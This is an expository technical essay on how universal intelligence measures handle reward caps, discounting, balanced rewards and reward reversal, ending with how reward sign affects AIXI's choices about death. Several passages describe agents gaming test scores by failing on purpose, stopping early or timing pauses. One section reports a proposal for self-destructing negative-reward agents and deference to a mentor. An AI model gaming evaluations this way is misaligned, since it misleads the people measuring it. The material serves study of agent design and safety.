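Their argument begins with the steady agent, which is ahead after 100 steps, and the exploring agent, which is ahead after 1,000. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) gives an earlier example with a third stage. The agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives its choice as the reward. One agent always chooses at random. Another chooses 0 for the first 100 steps, then 1 until step 5,000, and then chooses at random. The random agent leads by about 50 at step 100, but the other catches up at step 200 and leads by 2,400 at step 5,000. Legg and Hutter count the two as equally successful in the long run because they behave identically after step 5,000.

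Geometric discounting produces a definite ranking, but the ranking depends on γ. Legg and Hutter objected that this gives a different definition of intelligence for each γ.

Legg and Hutter found the quadratic weights 1/t² more promising, because they make an agent look ahead in proportion to its age, so nobody has to choose a fixed time scale. But an intelligence score measures value at the start, when the agent is youngest. The first step then carries 61% of the total weight and the first ten steps carry 94%, compared with 40% for the first ten steps under γ = 0.95. The steady agent has a value of 0.9 under both rules, while the exploring agent has about 0.206 with quadratic weights and 0.213 with γ = 0.95. At the start, quadratic weights favour quick results more strongly than γ = 0.95 does. Legg and Hutter don't raise this problem. They moved on because they saw a simpler and more general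 solution.

Discounting keeps the total reward finite and sets the relative importance of early and late rewards. Legg and Hutter leave both to the environment by requiring that its total reward never exceed 1. They call such an environment reward-summable. An agent's value is then its expected total reward, with no discount weights.

One of their examples is a playground slide. At step k, resting at the bottom earns 2^{−k−4}, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down on the step after a climb earns 2^{−k}. An agent that always climbs and slides earns a total of 1/3, while one that always rests earns 1/16. These rewards are constant values, 1/16 for resting and 1 for sliding, multiplied by the weights 2^{−k}. The measure includes both this environment and the version with weights of 20^{−k}, which is also reward-summable but in which the best policy is to rest.

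### Why the score stays finite

Capping total reward at 1 in each environment keeps an agent's score, Υ, at or below 1. Without the cap, a single environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step would make every agent's score infinite.

All environments must share the same limit on total reward, because Υ can be infinite even when each environment's total is finite. Suppose environment n gives a reward of 1 on each of the first n steps and nothing afterwards, whatever the agent does. Its total is n, and its weight in Υ is at least a constant times 1/(n log² n), so it contributes at least a constant times 1/log² n. The sum of these contributions over all n is infinite.

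The limit does not have to be 1. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) use an unspecified constant c instead, which makes c the highest possible score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the condition as a "technical constraint" that the sum of rewards is finitely bounded. That bound, like c, must be the same for every environment. Later work such as *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) also leaves any discounting to the environments, and that paper considers only environments in which the expected total reward is defined.

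### Is a cap on reward realistic?

Legg and Hutter consider the objection that the cap is unrealistic. A game such as chess can easily obey a limit on reward, but it seems odd to require this of the universe an agent lives in. They reply that the universe itself does not define a reward for a particular agent. Reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, like the pain a person feels on touching something hot.

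The agent can't have full control over this interpretation, because a perfect agent with full control would give itself the maximum reward all the time, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs. They consider it more accurate to separate the agent, the environment and a goal system that turns the environment's state into rewards. The cap then applies only to the goal system. For simplicity, they treat the goal system as part of the environment, and they suggest geometric or harmonic discounting as an easy way to enforce the cap.

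This reply shows that the cap limits the goals an agent can have but not how the world works. A goal system that gives a reward of 0.01 for every day a bridge stands would exceed the cap after 100 days. To meet the cap, its designer must reduce the reward for later days or end it. Someone still has to decide how much the distant future counts, although the decision may differ between environments.

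### The discounts inside the measure

The measure avoids choosing a discount sequence by including all the computable ones. Take any computable environment ν with rewards in [0, 1], and any computable positive weights w_1, w_2, … that add up to at most 1. Multiply the reward at each step t by w_t. The new environment, ν_w, is computable, and its total reward cannot exceed w_1 + w_2 + …, so it meets the cap. (The weights should be rational numbers, since Legg and Hutter allow only rational rewards.)

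A program for ν_w can consist of a program for ν, a program for the weights and some fixed instructions for combining them. Hence

K(ν_w) ≤ K(ν) + K(w) + c

for some constant c, and the weight of ν_w in Υ is at least 2^{−c} · 2^{−K(ν)} · 2^{−K(w)}. Discount sequences with short descriptions therefore count for more. For example, specifying γ to eight decimal places instead of two can take about 20 extra bits, which reduces the guaranteed weight to about a millionth.

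Averaging over all these weight sequences gives step t a combined weight of

W_t = Σ_w 2^{−K(w)} · w_t.

For each step t, one of the sequences puts half its weight on t and spreads the rest over the other steps. Describing this sequence takes little more than describing t, so W_t is at least a constant times 2^{−K(t)}. Leonid Levin's coding theorem implies that W_t is also at most a constant times 2^{−K(t)}. The average is therefore Hutter's universal discount, up to a constant factor. But an agent never faces this average directly, because each environment has its own weights, which the agent may be able to learn from its rewards.

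The reference machine now takes the place of γ. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, shows that for any chosen environment and any ε > 0, there is a machine on which every agent's score lies between V/2 and V/2 + ε, where V is the agent's value in that environment. On this machine, the one-bit program "1" is the program for the chosen environment, and the programs for all others begin with a long string of zeros.

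Suppose the chosen environment multiplies the steady and exploring agents' usual rewards by geometric weights that add up to 1. With γ = 0.95, the steady agent scores about 0.45 and the exploring agent about 0.11. With γ = 0.999, the steady agent still scores about 0.45, but the exploring agent scores about 0.47. Legg and Hutter removed the discount parameter from the formula, but the ranking still depends on which environment is chosen.

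Not every reward-summable environment is a discounted version of another. For example, an environment may give a reward of 1 when the agent solves a puzzle, however long that takes, so a slow solver receives as much reward as a fast one.

### Can the rewards come from a finite set?

The 2006 paper requires rewards to come from a finite set. The longer 2007 paper allows rewards to come from any subset of the rational numbers from 0 to 1, but it also requires finitely many percepts, so there can be only finitely many different rewards.

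This conflicts with the slide example, which needs infinitely many different rewards. If the set of possible rewards is finite, it has a smallest positive reward r_min, and a total of at most 1 leaves room for at most 1/r_min non-zero rewards. For example, if the possible rewards are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, no history can contain more than ten non-zero rewards. Multiplying rewards by ever smaller weights is then impossible.

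A lottery can replace the small rewards. Instead of giving a reward of w_t · r_t at step t, the environment gives 1 with probability w_t · r_t and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the same. The expected total is at most 1, but the actual total may be higher. For example, if every r_t is 1 and w_t = 2^{−t}, the agent receives a reward of 1 at least twice with probability about 1/4.

The lottery is therefore admissible only if the cap applies to the expected total. Legg and Hutter state in words the stricter condition that the total reward itself "can never exceed 1", and infer from it that the expected total is at most 1. Cope and McBurney (2023), in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, also describe a limit on the total. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* limits only the expected total, as does *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), which requires it to be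 at most 1 for every policy. The stricter condition is easier to enforce, because a program can keep a running total and withhold any reward that would take it above 1. Enforcing a limit on the expected total requires averaging over possible histories for every policy.

A different lottery satisfies even the stricter condition. The environment secretly draws one step T, choosing each step t with probability w_t. It pays the original reward r_T at that step and nothing at any other. If the weights add up to less than 1, it may never pay. The total is a single reward from the original finite set, so it never exceeds 1, and its expected value is the weighted sum of the rewards the agent would have earned at each step. With weights based on γ = 0.95, there is a 5% chance at each step that the environment pays the current reward, provided no earlier step was drawn.

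The cap therefore conflicts with the paper's own examples and with the method of shrinking rewards, but the measure can still include every computable discount sequence. However, the lottery makes learning harder because the agent sees at most one non-zero reward. After that, it cannot add to its total and can learn only from its observations.

### Hibbard's explicit weights

Hibbard writes the time weights into the formula instead:

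V(π, μ) = E[w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + …], with w_1 + w_2 + … = 1.

Hibbard's measure weights the rewards, which come from a finite set of rational numbers between 0 and 1, so it doesn't need to cap their total. Even an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1, so every value and the overall score still lie between 0 and 1. Hibbard comments that Legg and Hutter "combined" the weights into the rewards, but the two measures are not equivalent. His formula uses the same weights in every environment, so the tester again has to choose them.

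An agent also sees different rewards under the two definitions. Suppose action A always earns 0.1 and action B always earns 1, before the reward at step t is multiplied by 2^{−t}. Under Hibbard's definition, the agent sees these unweighted rewards. If the environment includes the weights in its rewards, an agent that first tries A at step 1 and B at step 6 sees 0.05 for A and about 0.016 for B. A crude learner that compares average rewards may then prefer A, even though it would quickly find that B is better if it saw the unweighted rewards.

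Hibbard identifies a drawback of using the same weight sequence in every environment. More complex environments take longer to learn, so by the time an agent has learned to act well, the remaining rewards may carry little weight. He argues that even the best agents' value would approach zero as environments become more complex. That claim is too general, because some complex environments are easy. Legg and Hutter describe one with a rich structure that always gives the maximum reward, whatever the agent does. But Hibbard's point holds where success requires long learning, and he suggests using different weights in different environments.

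Legg and Hutter's measure already allows agents time to learn. For any environment, it includes versions that put almost all the weight on rewards after the first million steps, and because a million has a short description, the delay adds few bits to the program. An agent that needs half a million steps to learn can still get nearly full value there. Versions that give reward early also remain in the sum, so learning quickly still raises the score. Hibbard considers it unclear how a measure should balance giving agents time to learn with treating speed of learning as part of intelligence.

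His own alternative uses only environments with finitely many internal states. The time weights and the number of steps counted depend on the number of states, so a tester can allow more time in larger environments. The number of environments is also finite, so the tester can even give more weight to the more complex ones.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) returns to a single geometric discount and writes γ^i into the value to make clear that the sum converges. His weights start at 1 and add up to 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.95 the upper limit on the score is 20 instead of 1.

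## What changes when intelligence tests use balanced rewards instead?

Nobody can use the universal intelligence measure directly as a test, but Legg and Hutter suggested in 2007 that a practical version could combine an agent's scores across a large sample of simulated environments. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) set out to design such a test for people, animals and programs. They found that the cap on total reward causes trouble when a test has to end, so they replaced it with positive and negative rewards that cancel out for an agent acting at random.

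### Why the cap does not suit a short test

With non-negative rewards, an agent's total can only rise as the test goes on, even if the agent acts at random, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how long the test lasted. Dividing by the number of steps doesn't help if the total never exceeds 1, because the average after n steps is then at most 1/n and tends to zero for every agent.

Under the cap, most of the reward is also usually available in the first steps, before the agent has time to learn. Environments that delay their reward for a million steps don't help, because a test of 100 steps would never reach it. Other environments meet the cap but are useless for testing, such as one that gives a reward of 1 after the first action, whatever it is, and 0 from then on.

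### Balanced and reward-sensitive environments

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe let each reward range from −1 to 1 and put no limit on the total. They also impose two conditions on the environments.

An environment is balanced if an agent that chooses its actions at random has an expected total reward of 0. Many familiar tasks need new scores to meet this condition. If a random player wins 1% of its games against some opponent, a reward of 0.99 for a win and −0.01 for a loss would balance the game, since 0.01 · 0.99 − 0.99 · 0.01 = 0. Negative rewards can be given without punishment. For example, an ape could receive nothing for a reward below −1/3, one piece of fruit for a reward from −1/3 to 1/3, and two pieces for anything higher.

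The other condition is that the agent must always be able to influence its reward. An environment is reward-sensitive for n steps if, after any sequence of actions, there are two continuations of equal length, at most n, that bring different total rewards. This rules out traps where the reward is 0 forever, but not all permanent mistakes. An agent that picks the wrong door may be stuck where all rewards lie between −1 and −0.9, as long as its actions still affect its reward there. Draughts fails the condition because some positions are lost whatever the player does, but a tester could fix this by scoring a loss after 45 moves above a loss after 25.

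The agent's score in an environment is its average reward per step. In a test of fixed length, unlike an endless run, every step affects this average.

### One game scored both ways

A game adapted from two of their examples shows the difference. At each step, the agent sees a white ball and a black ball in two of three cells and presses the button for one of the cells. Four arrangements are equally likely. The white ball is in the first cell in two of them, the second in one and the third in one. The black ball is never in the first cell.

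Under the balanced rule, pressing the white ball's button earns 1, the black ball's button −1 and the empty cell's button 0. A random agent presses each ball's button a third of the time, so its expected reward is 0. Under the capped rule, the white ball's button earns 2^{−k} at step k and the others earn nothing, so the total cannot exceed 1.

The table gives expected scores for four agents. The learner presses buttons at random for ten steps and then always presses the white ball's button, while the expert presses that button from the start.

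| Agent | Capped total, 10 steps | Capped total, 100 steps | Balanced average, 10 steps | Balanced average, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the first button | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learner | 0.333 | 0.334 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Expert | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1 | 1 |

With the capped total, the learner scores almost the same as the random agent, and both score below a robot that never looks at the balls. With the balanced average, the learner overtakes that robot after step 20.

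Much of this happens because rewards halve at each step, as in Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's example of a capped environment. If the white ball's button instead earned 0.05 at the first step and 5% less at each step after that, the learner would have about 0.73 after 100 steps and the first-button robot 0.50. Rewards that shrink more slowly can therefore rank these agents correctly. But the random agent's total would rise from 0.13 after 10 steps to 0.33 after 100, so scores from tests of different lengths would still not be comparable.

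### A test that can stop at any time

A tester also has to decide how difficult the environments should be and how long the agent should spend in each. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted the same test to work for fast and slow agents of any ability, and to give a usable score whenever it stopped. Their anytime test starts at complexity level 1 with a time limit of, say, one microsecond, and repeats three steps:

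1. Pick an unused balanced and reward-sensitive environment at the current level of complexity.
2. Let the agent act until the time limit, and record its average reward R.
3. Multiply the complexity level by 1 + R/2 and the time limit by 1.5.

The final score is the mean of all the recorded averages. Because K is incomputable, the test measures an environment's complexity as the length of its program plus the logarithm of its longest response time over a limited number of steps.

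The rule for changing levels discourages an agent from failing on purpose to get back to easy environments. After a perfect score the level rises by half, and the agent needs an average of −2/3 to bring it back down. Alternating between these two scores gives a mean of 1/6. If any small failure lowered the level, the same strategy could average about 0.5.

However, the test penalizes slow agents. The time limit for each round rises to nearly one second by round 35, and about 50 rounds fit into 21 minutes. An agent that needs a second for each action therefore scores zero in the first 35 rounds, and its score after 21 minutes cannot exceed 0.3 even if it plays the other 15 perfectly. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intended speed to count in short tests, but also give a version that limits the number of steps instead of the time.

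### When the agent controls the clock

When a test has a time limit, the agent can choose when to act as well as what to do. *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time* (Hernández-Orallo, 2010) compares students who work through exercises for half an hour. One student gets 10 of 15 right. Another guesses quickly and gets 50 of 5,000 right. The guesser has the higher total score but averages only 0.01 per exercise, compared with 0.67 for the first student.

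An agent can exploit averaging with a different trick. Suppose rewards of 1 and −1 are equally likely for a random agent. The agent acts quickly until its average is above zero and then does nothing for the rest of the test. Half the time it stops after one action with an average of 1. One time in eight it stops after three actions with an average of 1/3, and one time in sixteen after five with an average of 1/5. Its expected average is π/2 − 1, or about 0.57, although the environment is balanced. Hernández-Orallo gives 0.58, which is the value of the best possible stopping rule.

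His correction makes rewards expire while the agent is idle. If the agent has completed n actions, the last of them at time t_n, and the test ends at time τ, the score is the average of only the first n* rewards, where

n* = ⌊n · t_n/τ⌋,

and the brackets mean rounding down. An agent that acts until the end keeps nearly all its rewards. One that stops after a single lucky action has n* = 0, and so a score of 0, at any later time. Hernández-Orallo proved that in a balanced environment no random agent can keep a positive expected score by stopping for good, if the test goes on long enough.

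An agent can still raise its corrected score with well-timed pauses. Suppose an agent acts once a second and earns 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the test ends at second four, its score is 0. If the agent pauses and the test ends at second eight, only the first two rewards count and its score is 1. Pausing is risky because the agent doesn't know when the test will end, and after second sixteen the score is back to 0. Hernández-Orallo concluded that a tester can reduce such tactics but not eliminate them. Of the twelve desirable properties he lists, the corrected average in balanced environments has eleven, lacking only robustness against this kind of timing, while the total in capped environments has five.

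### The trials of 2011

The first trials used a simplified test that ignored the agent's speed. Each environment was a small network of cells that the agent could move between. Two simulated characters, Good and Evil, followed the same repeating sequence of moves, with Good leaving positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil leaving negative ones. The characters were otherwise identical, so a random agent's expected reward was 0.

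*Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) tested Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. Four agents ran for 10,000 steps in one environment with eight cells. The random agent's average reward tended to 0. An agent that moved towards Good whenever Good was in a neighbouring cell scored close to 0.5, Q-learning reached about 0.625, and an agent that could foresee Good's next move reached about 0.83. Over a larger set of environments, Q-learning's score fell as complexity rose, while the other three agents' scores barely changed.

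In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) then gave the same kind of test to 20 students and staff from a university department. Each person took 350 steps across seven environments, which ranged from three cells and 20 steps to nine cells and 80 steps. A Q-learning agent took the same tests and had a mean score of 0.259, compared with 0.237 for people, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.51). Both scored lower in more complex environments, and the correlation was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for people (−0.26).

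Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was not general enough, rather than that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. Sampling mostly simple environments had left little room for rich interaction or for building on earlier knowledge. The comparison also favoured the algorithm, since they had tried 400 combinations of its settings on such environments beforehand. They selected a discount factor of 0.35, which gives an effective horizon of three steps for ε = 0.05. An agent that looked so few steps ahead could match people only because these environments required very little long-range planning. A follow-up, *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012), examined environments that contain other agents.

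Shane Legg and Joel Veness stayed closer to the original measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They used randomly drawn programs as environments, written in a tiny programming language with eight basic instructions plus one they added for random symbols. Shorter programs came up more often, which reproduced the preference for simplicity without calculating K. Rewards ranged from −100 to 100.

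The test drops the cap because nobody can tell whether an arbitrary program will stay within it. It uses undiscounted trials of fixed length because geometric discounting would have given the least weight to the late steps, when an agent has learned the most. Experiments with discounting gave results similar to those of shorter trials without it.

Individual environments in this test need not be balanced. The first bit of each program determines whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards, and Legg and Veness ran every program with and without the reversal. A random agent's gains in one version cancel its losses in the other, so it scores 0 overall. An environment that always gives a reward of 100 doesn't affect the comparison between agents, because its reversed version always gives −100.

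In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness had expected. From lowest to highest score, they were a random agent, an agent that only tracked the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials all the learning agents scored lower, but only MC-AIXI dropped in the ranking, because it learns slowly. Trial length plays the same role as the lifetime m in AIXI, so the tester's choice of length also determines how much the test rewards slow but thorough learning.

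Legg and Veness suspected that the simple random patterns in the trial with people had suited an algorithm better than a human. Their own results were encouraging but narrow. The ranking held when they made small changes to the programming language, but they tried only one language.

### Reversing every reward

When rewards can be negative, an agent that uses its skill to collect punishments ought to score as far below zero as an agent that uses the same skill to collect rewards scores above it. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) worked out when this is true.

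For an agent π, let π′ be the agent that acts as π would if every reward in its history had the opposite sign. For an environment μ, let μ′ be the same environment with all rewards reversed. In the reversed ball game, the white ball costs 1 and the black ball earns 1. If π learns from its rewards to chase the white ball in the original game, π′ chases the white ball in the reversed game and collects −1 at each step. In general, V(π′, μ′) = −V(π, μ) whenever these values exist. Applying this to μ′ in place of μ gives V(π′, μ) = −V(π, μ′), and so

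Υ(π′) = Σ_μ 2^{−K(μ)} · V(π′, μ) = −Σ_μ 2^{−K(μ)} · V(π, μ′).

If K(μ) = K(μ′) for every environment, the last sum is just Υ(π) with its terms in a different order. Hence Υ(π′) = −Υ(π).

This is a condition on the reference machine, and an ordinary machine may violate it. For example, a machine could give most of the weight to an environment whose rewards always total 1, which would make every agent's score positive. Alexander and Hutter show that adding a bit that reverses the rewards, as Legg and Veness had done, makes any reference machine symmetric if histories are suitably encoded. An agent that ignores its rewards then scores exactly 0. The robot that always presses the first button earns 0.5 per step in the ball game, but it loses the same amount in the reversed game, which has the same weight.

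*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* proves that a weaker-looking requirement is enough. The measure only has to give 0 to every agent whose behaviour stays the same when all rewards change sign. Consider an agent that tosses a coin at the start and then acts as π or as π′ throughout. Changing the sign of all rewards swaps π and π′, which leaves the agent's overall behaviour the same, so it must score 0. Its score is also the average of Υ(π) and Υ(π′), so those two values must be equal and opposite.

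These theorems apply only where the total reward exists, and a cap no longer guarantees that once rewards can be negative. Non-negative rewards never lower the running total, so if it stays below 1, it must converge. But rewards of 1, −1, 1, −1, … give running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which stay between −1 and 1 but have no limit, so the agent has no value in that environment. Alexander and Hutter therefore exclude every environment in which some agent's expected total fails to converge or lies outside [−1, 1].

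This also excludes the balanced ball game, because the expert's total grows without limit. The theory and the practical tests therefore cover different environments. The symmetry argument still works for tests, because a sum over a fixed number of steps always exists. Average reward over infinitely many steps also gives the alternating stream a value of 0, but it fails on streams such as Hutter's, which has runs that double in length.

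It is debatable whether a negative score should count as low intelligence. Someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test must know the answers. Alexander and Hutter suggest that the absolute value of the score measures an agent's ability to push reward to either extreme, while the signed score measures performance. They regard both measures as valid.

### What each convention measures

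A capped total works better as a definition of intelligence than as a test score. Agents that learn quickly get higher totals, and nobody has to choose a trial length. In a short test, however, early luck can look like ability, and a random agent's total depends on the environment and on when the test stops.

A balanced average gives 0 the same meaning in every environment and counts late success in full, but it becomes less sensitive to the speed of learning as the test gets longer. In the ball game, a learner that needs 10 random steps scores 0.9 after 100 steps, while one that needs 100 scores 0. After a million steps, they score 0.99999 and 0.9999.

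Reversing rewards across a whole set of environments removes the advantage of blind luck, even when individual environments are unbalanced. But an agent that scores 0 may then either ignore reward or seek reward in half the environments and punishment in the other half.

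## Why does the sign of the rewards matter to an agent that can die?

Negative rewards can change AIXI's behavior as well as its score, because the probabilities its mixture ξ assigns to the next percept may sum to less than 1. The value function multiplies each future reward by the probability of receiving the percepts up to that point. If the percepts stop at step 10, later steps add nothing to the total, just as if the agent were still running and earning 0. Whether stopping is good or bad for the agent depends on the other rewards it could get.

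### Missing probability as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. After history h_{<t} and action a_t, this chance in environment ν is

L_ν(h_{<t} a_t) = 1 − Σ_{e_t} ν(e_t | h_{<t} a_t).

A policy chooses each new action in response to the latest percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again.

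Another way to model death is as a state that the agent can never leave. Martin and colleagues turn each environment ν into an environment ν′ by adding a death percept with reward 0. This percept has exactly the probability that was missing from ν, so the probabilities in ν′ add up to 1. Once it appears, it repeats forever, whatever the agent does. Every policy has the same value in ν and ν′, because histories without the death percept have the same probabilities and rewards in both, and each death percept adds 0 to the value.

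The agent therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although nobody wrote that number into its goal. Its world model doesn't need an explicit description of death either.

### Rewards above and below zero

Death is worth 0, which is the lowest possible value when rewards lie in [0, 1] and the highest when they lie in [−1, 0]. Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that knows its environment and has at least one action with a non-zero value. If no reward is negative, this agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death, because another action is worth more. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever it can, because every other action is worth less.

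In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, death is only a risk. Action 1 always earns 1. Action 2 earns 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. With discount weights 2^{−t}, always taking action 1 is worth ½ + ¼ + … = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward at step t with probability 2^{−t}, so this policy is worth 2 · (¼ + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. The agent therefore chooses the safe action, action 1.

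If we subtract 3 from every reward, action 1 earns −2 and action 2 earns −1. The values become −2 and −1/3, so the agent prefers the deadly action.

Let S(π) be the expected share of the discount weight that falls on steps when the agent is alive under policy π. Adding a constant b to every reward adds b · S(π) to the policy's value. If the probabilities add up to 1, S(π) is 1 for every policy, so the constant doesn't change how policies rank. In the perilous environment, S is 1 for the safe policy of always taking action 1 and ⅓ for always taking action 2. Lowering every reward by the same amount therefore reduces the safe policy's value by three times as much as the other's.

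| Change to every reward | Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Value of always 1 | Value of always 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Halve | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Halve, then subtract 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 2 |
| Subtract 3 | −2 and −1 | −2 | −0.33 | 2 |

The second and third rows show that the choice can change even if no reward is negative. Both pairs of rewards lie in the usual interval [0, 1], so that convention alone doesn't determine how much risk the agent accepts. That also depends on which outcome has a reward of 0, because death is worth the same as that outcome repeated forever.

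The horizon also affects the agent's choice. Under geometric weights, subtracting any number larger than γ from the original rewards makes the agent switch to action 2. The weights 2^{−t} correspond to γ = 0.5. With γ = 0.95, always taking action 2 is worth only about 0.1, compared with 1 for playing safe, because the agent loses a much longer future if it dies. If the rewards are negative, a longer horizon makes death more attractive instead.

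Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this effect as a safety device. An agent with only negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it could, and its designers would not have to specify in advance which behaviour is too dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is a hazard and that it is hard to design a safe way for it to end itself. The proposal depends on the agent expecting its percepts to stop when its hardware is destroyed.

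### What AIXI comes to believe about its own death

AIXI has to estimate its risk of death from experience, but all its experience is of surviving. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment μ with a normalised version that produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never ends. Each time the agent survives a step that could have killed it under μ, it gives the normalised version more weight relative to μ. Only the agent's death would be evidence for μ over the normalised version, and the agent cannot learn from its own death.

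Suppose an agent considers only two candidate environments, with equal weight: the perilous one with its original rewards, and a harmless version in which action 2 always earns 2. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 in the perilous environment and 2 in the harmless one, an average of 4/3, so the agent prefers it to action 1. If the agent is still running after ten steps, the weight of the perilous environment has fallen from ½ to 1/1025, and the agent puts its chance of dying at the next step at about 0.05%. If the environment is really perilous, the chance is still 50%, and an agent that knew this would have taken action 1 from the start.

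Martin and colleagues proved that if μ is computable, AIXI's estimated chance of dying at the next step tends to zero with probability 1, however dangerous μ is. This limit applies only to runs that never end. An agent that always takes action 2 in the perilous environment is almost certain to die eventually, so the theorem applies to almost none of its runs. The shift in weights after ten steps doesn't depend on the limit.

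AIXI may still believe that an action it never takes is deadly. In an example from the paper, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. As long as AIXI avoids the jump, its observations can't show whether the fall would kill it, so it has no reason to revise its belief. It comes to expect that it will stay alive, but it doesn't conclude that it can't die.

### Missing probability as ignorance

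Not everyone accepts that the missing probability represents death. Leike and Hutter speak informally of an environment that has "ended", but they decline to discuss whether it is reasonable to expect this.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program may stop producing percepts when nothing threatens the agent, and an agent may expect percepts to continue after its hardware is destroyed, such as a black image and a reward of 0 at every step. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) regards semimeasures as mainly a formal necessity. He also objects to interpreting the missing probability as a chance that the universe ends. If a binary sequence can encode any prediction problem, he suggests, it could encode that possibility too.

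Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance, so a program that stops has failed to make a prediction rather than predicted the agent's death. The agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one, with a distribution for every way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations.

The agent still needs a rule for choosing between policies. Wyeth and Hutter examine the Choquet integral, which is the pessimistic value from their computability results. It values each policy under whichever distribution in the set is worst for it. For a non-negative utility u, the formula is

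∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that ν definitely gives to a utility of at least b. Suppose an agent takes action 2 once, and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. It is certain to get at least 1 and has a guaranteed probability of ½ of getting 2. The integral is 1 + ½ = 1.5, the same as if the missing half of the probability always led to a reward of 1.

Over the whole perilous environment, the worst continuation earns 1 at every missing step. These steps carry two thirds of the weight, so always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter note that this Choquet value is higher than the standard value. It is also higher than the value of playing safe, so the agent now takes action 2.

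The two values agree only when the lowest possible reward is 0, since the worst continuation is then the same as death.

Under the Choquet integral, adding the same constant to all rewards doesn't change the agent's choice, because the worst possible reward shifts too and every policy's value changes by the same amount. But the choice does depend on which rewards count as possible. If 0 is included, the value of always taking action 2 falls from 4/3 to 2/3 and the agent takes the safer action, even though neither action ever earns 0.

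Wyeth and Hutter also doubt that an agent should be pessimistic just because it is ignorant. Their main results in favour of the Choquet integral are mathematical. The integral includes the standard value as a special case and has better computability properties. Cole Wyeth's post *AIXI with general utility functions* describes the work as one line of evidence that might justify pessimism, with implications that need further study.

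### Normalising the probabilities

Another option is to remove the gap. Solomonoff's normalisation divides the probability of each percept by the total for all percepts:

ν_norm(e_t | h_{<t} a_t) = ν(e_t | h_{<t} a_t) / Σ_e ν(e | h_{<t} a_t).

For a mixture, this roughly means ignoring every environment that makes no prediction at the current step. In the perilous environment, it removes the risk completely, so action 2 always earns 2. The table compares the three approaches, using two lists of possible rewards for the Choquet integral.

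| Treatment of missing probability | Always 1 | Always 2 | Always 1, after subtracting 3 | Always 2, after subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Worst case, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Worst case, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −7/3 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

Subtracting 3 changes which policy is better only in the first row. Normalisation keeps the ranking unchanged by leaving the danger out of the calculation, which is a serious mistake if the missing probability represents death.

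Some evidence suggests that normalisation helps an agent learn. Suppose an adversary chooses every odd bit of a sequence, and every even bit repeats the one before it. An earlier result shows that Solomonoff's unnormalised mixture can fail to learn this pattern, while the normalised one always learns it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use this result to show that a variant of AIXI, which predicts its own actions along with its percepts, can learn any deterministic environment if its mixture is normalised. Whether anything similar holds for random environments is an open problem. The result also doesn't directly concern AIXI's mixture ξ, which takes the actions as given instead of predicting them.

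Normalising Solomonoff's mixture weakens its computability. Leike and Hutter show that an algorithm can approximate the original mixture from below, but that the normalised version is only limit computable. Sterkenburg asks why, in that case, one shouldn't use a mixture of all limit computable probability distributions. Wyeth and Hutter note that there seems to be no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability.

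*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose true rewards lie in [0, 1] but which considers rewards as low as −L possible, for some large number L. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar plans, and it hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below. For simplicity, Ebtekar and Cohen assign a reward of 0 to percepts that never arrive. They expect their results to hold also under normalisation or with any other default reward between −L and 1. They also describe a version in which the agent's models contain only rewards from 0 to 1 and every missing reward counts as −L, so the agent's caution comes entirely from the missing probability.

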